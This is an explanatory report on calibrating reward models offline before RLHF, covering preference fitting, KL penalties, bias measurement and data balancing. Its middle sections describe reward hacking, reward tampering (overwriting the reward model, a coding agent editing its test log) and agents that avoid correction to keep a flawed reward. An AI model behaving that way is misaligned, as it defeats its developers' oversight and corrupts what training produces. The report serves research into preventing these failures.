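# Offline reward-model calibration before online learning

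## What does it mean to calibrate a reward model offline?

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, usually a language model's answer to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Games have built-in scores, but nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good short story, so developers collect human judgements and train a reward model on them to do the scoring. Offline calibration is the work developers do on the reward model before using it in reinforcement learning. They choose and balance the judgements it learns from, and they correct the scores it produces.

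The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person compared two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent learned from the network's scores. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers of language models later adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

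A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. A language model is itself a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before reinforcement learning, typically a model already tuned on examples of good answers. The true reward is what the designers want from a response, and the proxy reward is the learned score that training raises. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so experiments need a substitute for it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a "gold" reward model, much larger than the proxies, in place of human labellers. Other researchers use fresh human ratings or an outside benchmark. Any curve of "true reward" in this literature is therefore an imperfect measurement.

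Preference judgements are no longer the default source of reward for language models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe program checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code, as the current standard, because a policy can train against them for much longer. Where no program can check the answer, developers often have a language model judge each response against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of, so Baldo and colleagues think preference models remain valuable in open-ended work like counselling and fiction.

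One model can learn from all of these sources at once. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes training with rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, a rubric judge for research reports, and, for tasks that can't be verified, a reward model trained on curated preference data.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

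The data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the reference policy produces both responses and human labellers choose between them. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores, at least in some domains.

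Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 judgements out of 100 will favour A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning.

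Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs in the data. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Each pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make. A vote for A therefore pushes with a force of 0.27 and a vote for B with a force of 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 vote for A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the scores don't change. Training therefore settles where predicted probabilities equal observed frequencies, if the network is flexible enough and there is enough data. Real reward models often miss that point, and they can't be expected to reach it on responses unlike those in the data.

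The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The level of a score is therefore arbitrary, although the gap between two responses to the same prompt is meaningful. A response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another.

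Bradley-Terry also simplifies how people judge responses. It gives each response a single hidden quality and assumes that disagreement vanishes as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability at or below 0.95, however large the gap.

### Optimising a policy against the scores

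In the next stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where x is a prompt and y a response. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses the policy now gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that it used to give rarely. The weight β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

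new policy(y | x) = reference policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training by small steps need not get all the way there, but the formula gives the place it is heading for.

If the reference policy gives each of the same two responses half the time, the new policy gives A 52% of the time with β = 10, 73% with β = 1, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns modest score differences into near-certainties and gives the reference policy's probabilities little weight. It can also make rare responses common. If the reference policy gives some response once in 10,000 times and the reward model scores it one point above every alternative, the new policy gives that response about 0.03% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it does so more than two thirds of the time, even if the extra point was a mistake.

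Rafailov and colleagues write that the first purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety. The penalty can be very weak in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might not be needed at all.

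Because r and β enter the solution only as a ratio, the scale of the scores matters as much as their order. Multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, a point central to the analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. Accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, cannot detect this difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs on which the reward model and the true reward agree about the order. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged may still change what the policy learns, for better or worse.

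### Reward hacking

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to write short stories, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. The reward score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the language model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

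This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Here, the benchmark stands in for the true reward. The word "galactic" had become a spurious feature, a property that correlates with high scores but doesn't make a response better. Length and flattery are more familiar examples.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in where they put the threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the policy it started from. This excludes a policy that improves and then loses half of its gain. Its designers would surely want to know about that loss, so this report uses the wider definition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that,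 across all policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a policy can't learn from a constant reward. A useful but imperfect proxy therefore can't be made safe against every possible policy. The realistic aim is a proxy that stays reliable for the policies that training actually produces.

### Three things called calibration

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that "calibration" has several senses in work on human feedback. Some authors use it to mean a language model's confidence in its own answers, which is a separate subject. Three other uses concern the reward model.

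**Confidence calibration** means, as in statistics, that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For a reward model, people should prefer the higher-scored response in about 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1 and about 95% of pairs with a gap of 3. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with it more often than its scores implied. The researchers took this as grounds for trusting the scores as a training signal, but only for responses like those in the training data and within the range of scores they had checked. Some papers use a weaker definition, such as *WildReward* (2026), which defines a well-calibrated reward model as one whose accuracy rises with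 its confidence. A model could meet that condition while being overconfident throughout.

Even the strict version can miss errors, because it concerns averages. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of day on which the forecast is 30% rain. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the pooled record is perfect but the forecast is wrong for both. The same can happen with a reward model. Suppose that at a score gap of 1, people agree with the model 63% of the time when the higher-scored response is the longer one and 83% of the time when it is the shorter one, and that the two cases are equally common. The average is 73%, so a check that pools all the pairs finds no error. Yet the reward model overrates length, and a policy can learn to exploit this during training.

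**Agreement with people on counterfactual pairs** addresses that gap. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. In a jargon pair about the benefits of exercise, one answer mentions healthy blood pressure and the other "hemodynamic homeostasis". A language model rewrote each response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to undo the change, so both responses in the pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote became the standard.

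The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A high skew rate is not a fault if people have the same preference. The preference models in the study chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models among them disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, since people mostly liked the lists too. For jargon and for vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%. Both rates are necessary because reward models and people can favor a feature equally often but on different pairs. They chose the flattering version at similar rates, for example, yet disagreed on a substantial share of the individual pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, all these figures could be off by several points, though hardly by enough to make the disagreement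 on jargon low. This kind of calibration doesn't use probabilities, only which response has the higher score.

**Score correction** is a procedure that developers apply to a finished reward model, whereas the other two senses describe properties the model may have. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat the score as a sum, r = r* + b(c), where r* is the score the model should have given, c is a measurable characteristic such as length, and b is a bias that depends only on c. To correct for length, they estimate b from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it. Suppose response A has 2,000 characters and scores 1.2, response B has 500 and scores 0.2, and responses of about those lengths average 0.9 and 0.1. Length then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0-point gap between A and B. Removing it leaves a gap of 0.2, which lowers the predicted probability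 that A is preferred from 73% to 55%. The procedure needs no new labels or further training, and Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

Huang and colleagues assume that, over the whole dataset, the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. If longer answers really are somewhat better on the prompts in question, the subtraction removes some of the real difference in quality along with the bias, and the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

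Other methods calibrate towards different targets. *CHARM* (2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. If a language model wins far more often under the reward model than its Arena rating implies, the calibration brings its win rate closer to the implied one. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a response's rank among the reference policy's own answers, so a score of 0.9 would mean that the response beats 90% of them. Scores would then have the same meaning across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. A reward model trained on one of Anthropic's datasets missed this target on most of the ten prompts tested, by amounts that varied between prompts.

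From here on, "offline calibration" refers to this whole family of methods, and "confidence calibration" refers only to the match between probabilities and frequencies. Offline calibration also includes curating and balancing the preference data. Curating means selecting, filtering or relabelling the preference pairs before the reward model learns from them. Balancing means arranging the pairs so that a feature such as length appears about as often in rejected responses as in chosen ones, because the reward model can otherwise learn to reward the feature itself. Like score correction, both change the proxy before the policy trains on it. The KL penalty is not offline calibration, because it constrains the policy without changing the scores. The evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues devised against words like "galactic" are also excluded, because a language model writes them during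 policy training in response to the policy's emerging behavior.

### Offline and online

Offline work uses a fixed set of responses, which may be large and varied but doesn't grow during the work. In online learning, the policy produces new responses, receives scores for them and changes as a result, so its next responses come from a slightly different policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed how much can be done offline with direct preference optimization. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that preference pairs train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training.

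Papers define "online" differently. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses "online RLHF" for a loop in which people label the updated policy's outputs, developers retrain the reward model on those labels, and the policy trains again. This report calls learning online whenever the policy learns from its own fresh behaviour, even if the reward model stays frozen. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model and agent at the same time, which is online in both senses. They reported that feedback collected during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

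Online learning can also continue after release, with the deployed system changing in response to its users. If training goes wrong before release, developers can stop it and discard the policy before anyone has used it. After release, the policy affects people while it is changing, and the feedback comes from whoever is using it. Learning from user data can still be offline. The reward model in *WildReward* learns from people's everyday conversations with language models, but developers can collect such conversations first and then fit the reward model to them while no policy is changing.

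A reward model that stays frozen during the online phase can become less reliable as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* explains that the reward model is trained on outputs from the initial policy, which mostly earn low scores, so its scores can diverge from human preferences in the high range that the improving policy reaches. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model, but this is slow and expensive.

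## Why settle the reward before the agent learns online?

Besides adding expense, retraining the reward model while the policy trains lets the policy's behaviour affect what the reward model learns. An agent might then raise its score by influencing that learning instead of doing the task better. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested reward pretraining as a defence. Developers train a fixed reward function ahead of time by ordinary supervised learning, separately from any interaction with the environment.

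They gave two examples of what it might defend against. One is a feedback loop, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them more clicks and makes them look even more popular. The other is what they called environmental embedding. A physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom could interfere with it, as a board-game program might tamper with the sensor that counts its points.

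Pretraining handles the feedback loop well, because clicks that arrive after the reward function is finished can't change it. It is less clear how pretraining protects the device, since the finished reward function is still stored on a computer. Amodei and colleagues call pretraining only a possible defence and warn that it "forfeits the ability to further learn the reward function", which may create other vulnerabilities. Another remedy on their list treats the fixed reward function as part of the problem, because a static object can't respond to a powerful agent's attempts to game it. This remedy uses a reward function that actively searches for behaviour the system rates highly and people rate low.

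### Steering what the reward model learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward and maximises it at the same time. They describe the learning process as a rule that takes the full record of what the agent did and observed, h, and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from facts about the world:

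P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where each μ is one way the world might be. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they have no effect on which reward function is correct.

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can influence some unriggable ones.

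In the paper's running example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Rewards come more easily in banking, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function gets 10 and one who adopts the doctor's gets 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. Suppose instead that each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. Asking either parent then gives a 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because whenever the parents would disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". This process is riggable, because the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

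Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to the banker's reward function and a reward of 9, while the father's answer leads to the doctor's and a reward of 1. But the banker's function would give 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's would give 0 for asking the mother. Asking the mother is therefore worse under either function, and the child does it only because it also changes which function applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes this kind of sacrifice when the learning process is unriggable.

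They also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Until an agent asked a parent, its reward function gave each career a weight of one half. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight to the money without asking, for a nominal reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its reward under the correct reward function was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent that treated the mother's answer as settled from the start.

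Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

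Fixing the reward in advance prevents the agent from influencing it. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process because it cannot change what was written, whereas an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour can write the reward itself. A third option is to use the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, but the agent then has to estimate something that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable, so avoiding rigging means settling a great deal beforehand.

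Unlike today's language models, the agents in this theory are scored by whichever reward function they end up with, so they can raise their score by changing that function. In ordinary RLHF, the current reward model scores each response, and the update gives a response no credit for its effect on later reward models. Persuasive but wrong answers may convince labellers and so shape the next reward model, but training doesn't directly favour them for that reason. The theory applies more directly to agents that plan ahead across updates, or whose tasks last long enough to include an update.

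### Tampering with the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) extend the analysis from the learning process to everything that produces the reward. They ask when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. The agent might change the reward function by altering its program or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It might also falsify the information the reward function receives.

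In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, and it can flip the reward for rocks or diamonds by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will observe makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects them all.

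One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy, a negative reward for planning to replace the reward function. But an agent that judges plans this way may resist correction. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, the best plan by its current reward function is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

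Everitt and colleagues don't discuss pretrained reward models separately, but we can use their distinctions to work out what freezing one would do. The agent would no longer gain from swaying the people who give feedback, because their later judgements wouldn't affect its scores. It would also gain nothing from avoiding correction, as long as developers plan none. If they intend to retrain the reward model after the current run, an agent that plans beyond that run could face the same incentives as before.

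Other incentives remain after developers stop updating the reward model. An agent with access to the model's file can still overwrite it, and an agent can also falsify the model's inputs. In one version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and a coding agent might edit the test log that its scorer reads. An agent can also score highly without tampering, by finding behaviour that the reward model overrates. Everitt and colleagues set this last problem aside, noting that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward, which offline calibration attempts to do.

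### A fixed reward keeps its mistakes

The main objection to settling the reward first is that its errors stay in place while the agent learns. Suppose that developers have a perfect but expensive way of judging outcomes and train a reward model to imitate it. The reward model may match the expensive judge closely on cases like those in its training data. But there are vastly more possible cases, and the model very likely scores some unfamiliar bad outcome higher than every good one. Image classifiers have this weakness. When researchers search for the input that a classifier rates as most dog-like, they don't get a picture of a dog. Amodei and colleagues raised the same worry about learned rewards, which an agent may be able to hack if they take pathologically high values along even one dimension.

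Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run works if the agent has to try a behaviour before it can exploit it. But an agent that plans can use its own model of the world to find a course of action that the reward model overrates, and carry it out without having tried it before. If that first attempt does serious damage, the new label comes too late to prevent it. Such an agent may also predict that people will correct the reward model, and the correction would count as a loss under its current scores. It would then have the same reason to avoid people as the agent that collects rocks.

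For a capable planner, then, neither freezing the reward model nor updating it is enough. Both approaches depend heavily on how good the reward model is before the agent acts, so developers have a reason to improve it offline even if they intend to retrain it later.

It is hard to know how serious the problem would be. A very good reward model might give its highest scores to outcomes close to the ones people would like best, in which case its errors would do little harm. Developers could also penalise outcomes unlike anything in the training data, since it is easier to recognise an unfamiliar outcome than to score it correctly. But the penalty would also discourage some unfamiliar outcomes that people would welcome.

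### Consulting a reward model and learning from one

The planner in this argument uses the reward model every time it makes a decision, as a chatbot does on a small scale when it drafts sixteen replies and sends the one with the highest score. The reward model is the agent's working notion of good behaviour, so correcting a score can change the agent's choice at once. The reward model has to be right about whichever option scores highest, and a wider search gives more chances for an option to score highest by mistake. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to this design. An agent that maximises a grader's verdict on its plans for making diamonds, instead of valuing the diamonds themselves, needs a grader that no plan can fool, which Turner considers ridiculously hard to build.

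In most language models trained with RLHF, the scores instead shape the policy's weights during training, and the released system can answer without the reward model. Errors in the scores affect the policy only through responses it produced during training. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives an overrated response once in 10,000 times, and the ideal solution makes that response common when β is small. If the policy produces 1,000 responses to the prompt during training, there is about a 90% chance that the overrated one never appears, in which case the error has no direct effect. With 100,000 responses, it would almost certainly appear.

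The distinction doesn't make a trained policy safe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned helper model if the helper directly supplies the system's training signal or if the system becomes aware of its own situation. A reward model used for training meets the first condition by definition.

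In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a policy trained by reinforcement learning probably won't come to value reward above all else, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include the algorithms commonly used in RLHF. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but training has strengthened its decisions to collect trash and never a decision to go for the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button.

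In reply to the objection that training selects for high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in the can. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly don't aim at it. Turner still expects capable agents to care about reward to some degree, as some people do, and calls parts of this model weakly held.

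Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. He doubted that limited exploration would prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Real reward models never match the task perfectly. For example, if a reward model scores long answers too highly, a policy that predicts the scores will pad its answers and outscore a policy that only tries to help.

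Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replied that a small advantage in reward needn't be decisive, because other parts of training, such as regularisation (pressure towards simpler or less extreme solutions), could favour a policy that scores slightly lower. Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on how often the reward and the task diverge. Turner's account is plausible if they diverge only in extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest. Preference-based training seems much closer to the second case, at least with present reward models.

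Behaviour during training may not show what motivates a policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a policy that seeks reward and one with a patchwork of learned habits can both do very well under reinforcement learning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on what motivated it.

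Offline calibration matters on either account. If Turner is right, a reward model shapes the policy's notion of good behaviour by strengthening some habits and not others. Removing the bonus for length before training begins keeps padding from becoming a habit that later training has to undo. If Christiano is right, the policy may learn to predict the scores, and a capable one could then exploit an error in the reward model that it had never exploited before, much like a planner that consults the reward model directly. Better calibration would help here too, because a policy gains less from predicting scores that rarely depart from what people want.

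Either kind of shaping is limited when the reward depends only on visible behaviour. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying, which is equivalent in training to a penalty for getting caught lying. More careful labelling would catch more lies, but the reward model still could not penalise the ones that nobody can detect.

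## Does balancing the data remove biases from the reward model?

Balancing reduces most of the biases that researchers have measured, but rarely removes them. A bias can start with a modest imbalance in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which is used for many open reward models. When only one response was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

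Bharadwaj and colleagues don't calculate what this would do to a policy, but the formulas for Bradley-Terry training and for the best policy give an estimate. Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a response is a list. It learns nothing from pairs in which both responses are lists or neither is. On the other pairs, training converges to a predicted probability of 0.655 that the list is preferred, so a list scores ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points higher. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing a list by exp(0.64 / β). Suppose the reference policy writes lists half the time. At β = 1 the multiplier is 1.9, and the best policy writes lists 65.5% of the time, which matches the annotators' preference rate. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 608, and it writes lists 99.8% of the time.

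This arithmetic assumes that the reward model scores only one feature, that the reference policy writes lists half the time on every prompt, and that training reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model also scores the content. If the lists were often the better answers anyway, their content can explain part of the 65.5%, and the model can give the format a smaller bonus. But even a small bonus matters when the KL penalty is weak. Annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs that differed on it, which gives a bonus of only 0.18. At β = 0.1, that would still raise a policy's use of jargon from 50% to 85% of the time.

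Real reward models rely on such features more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, on the counterfactual pairs described earlier, which isolate five features such as length and jargon. They correlated the difference in each feature with the choice between the two responses. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's, so people mildly disliked the features the reward model favoured. The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, and people chose it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

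It is less certain that the imbalances caused these biases. Lists and jargon were more common among the chosen responses, but 54.4% is a slight imbalance. The reward models may have inherited some of their biases from the language models they were built on.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Collecting more comparisons does not remove a bias if the new pairs contain the same coincidence. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Both rules fit every level with the coin on the right, so more of these levels would not help the agent tell them apart. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model comes to depend on something that merely accompanies the real cause.

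Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that ordinary reward-model training can't always distinguish a feature that causes preferences from one that is only correlated with them. Suppose each extra unit of quality always comes with one extra unit of length. One reward model gives 2 points per unit of quality, another gives 2 points per unit of length, and a third gives 1 point per unit of each. All three predict the same preference probability for every pair, so their losses are equal however many pairs there are, and the data provide no reason to prefer any of them.

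In practice the match is rarely perfect. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 98% of pairs. A larger dataset then contains more of the informative 2%, and with enough of them training can in principle identify the cause. But a reward model that judged by length alone would be right on 98% of the training pairs and 98% of any test set collected in the same way, so the bias would be hard to detect from the loss or test score.

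Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preference labels from a known true reward, so they could check what the learned reward had missed. Each reward model learned from 52,326 preference pairs, and its inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

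| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from in front of the face, where the two measures fall together, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding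 them. Adding more recordings from the front would not have corrected this, because the model also needed a few from behind the head to tell the two measures apart.

In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues also removed irrelevant inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. The policy improved greatly, although the reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly. Developers of language models can't remove length and tone in the same way, because both are part of the response that the reward model scores. They can instead change the pairs it is trained on.

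### Adding pairs that break the link

The useful pairs are those in which the cause and its companion come apart. Ordinary data contain few of them, so researchers manufacture more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response had the feature they wanted to discourage. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, for example by putting jargon into a weak answer about exercise, and left the preference label unchanged. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for lists and jargon they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena.

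Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models chose the exaggerated version and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no improvement. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, although both changes are within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection. Before the fix, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people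 did, and flattery less often than people did. The added feature is always in the rejected response of the new pairs, so training lowers the feature's score even if it wasn't too high to begin with.

After the fix, the reward models still disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes, since 14% to 28% of individual votes, depending on the feature, also went against the majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much jargon or vagueness a policy would still learn from them.

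**RRM**, the method of Liu and colleagues, balances features without anyone having to list them. It relies on the fact that a good answer depends on the question, whereas a response carries its length, bullet points or stock opening phrase to any question. Take a prompt about exercise, with its chosen and rejected responses, and borrow both responses from each of two other prompts, say on tax and cooking. The six responses make 15 pairs, all treated as answers to the exercise prompt:

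- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight set an exercise answer against a borrowed one, and the exercise answer wins.
- Six set two borrowed answers against each other, and the label is a tie.

Across the whole dataset, each response wins four of the added comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt is therefore equally common among the winners and losers of the added pairs. Consider the reward model whose only input was whether a response was a list. If the added pairs compare a list with a non-list as often as the original pairs do, the selection rate would fall from 65.5% to about 51%, and the model's bonus for lists would shrink from 0.64 to 0.04. At β = 0.1, the policy would then write lists 60% of the time instead of 99.8%.

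Most of the added pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept only the pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Filtering disturbs the exact balance, but it concentrates training on the pairs that the ordinary reward model predicted poorly. The chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time in the original data, and much closer to half the time in the new dataset.

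Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that such features matter less in mathematics and code, where they suggest using other kinds of reward.

Liu and colleagues also tested how the reward models affected policies trained with them. The language model Gemma 2 9B generated five responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and direct preference optimization trained the language model on the resulting pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a baseline's and the win rate is statistically adjusted for length, the policy won 33.5% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. The policy trained with RRM also gave shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters rather than 2,416. In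 another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses before training the reward models. When selecting the best of 8 or 64 candidates, RRM picked responses with the added phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

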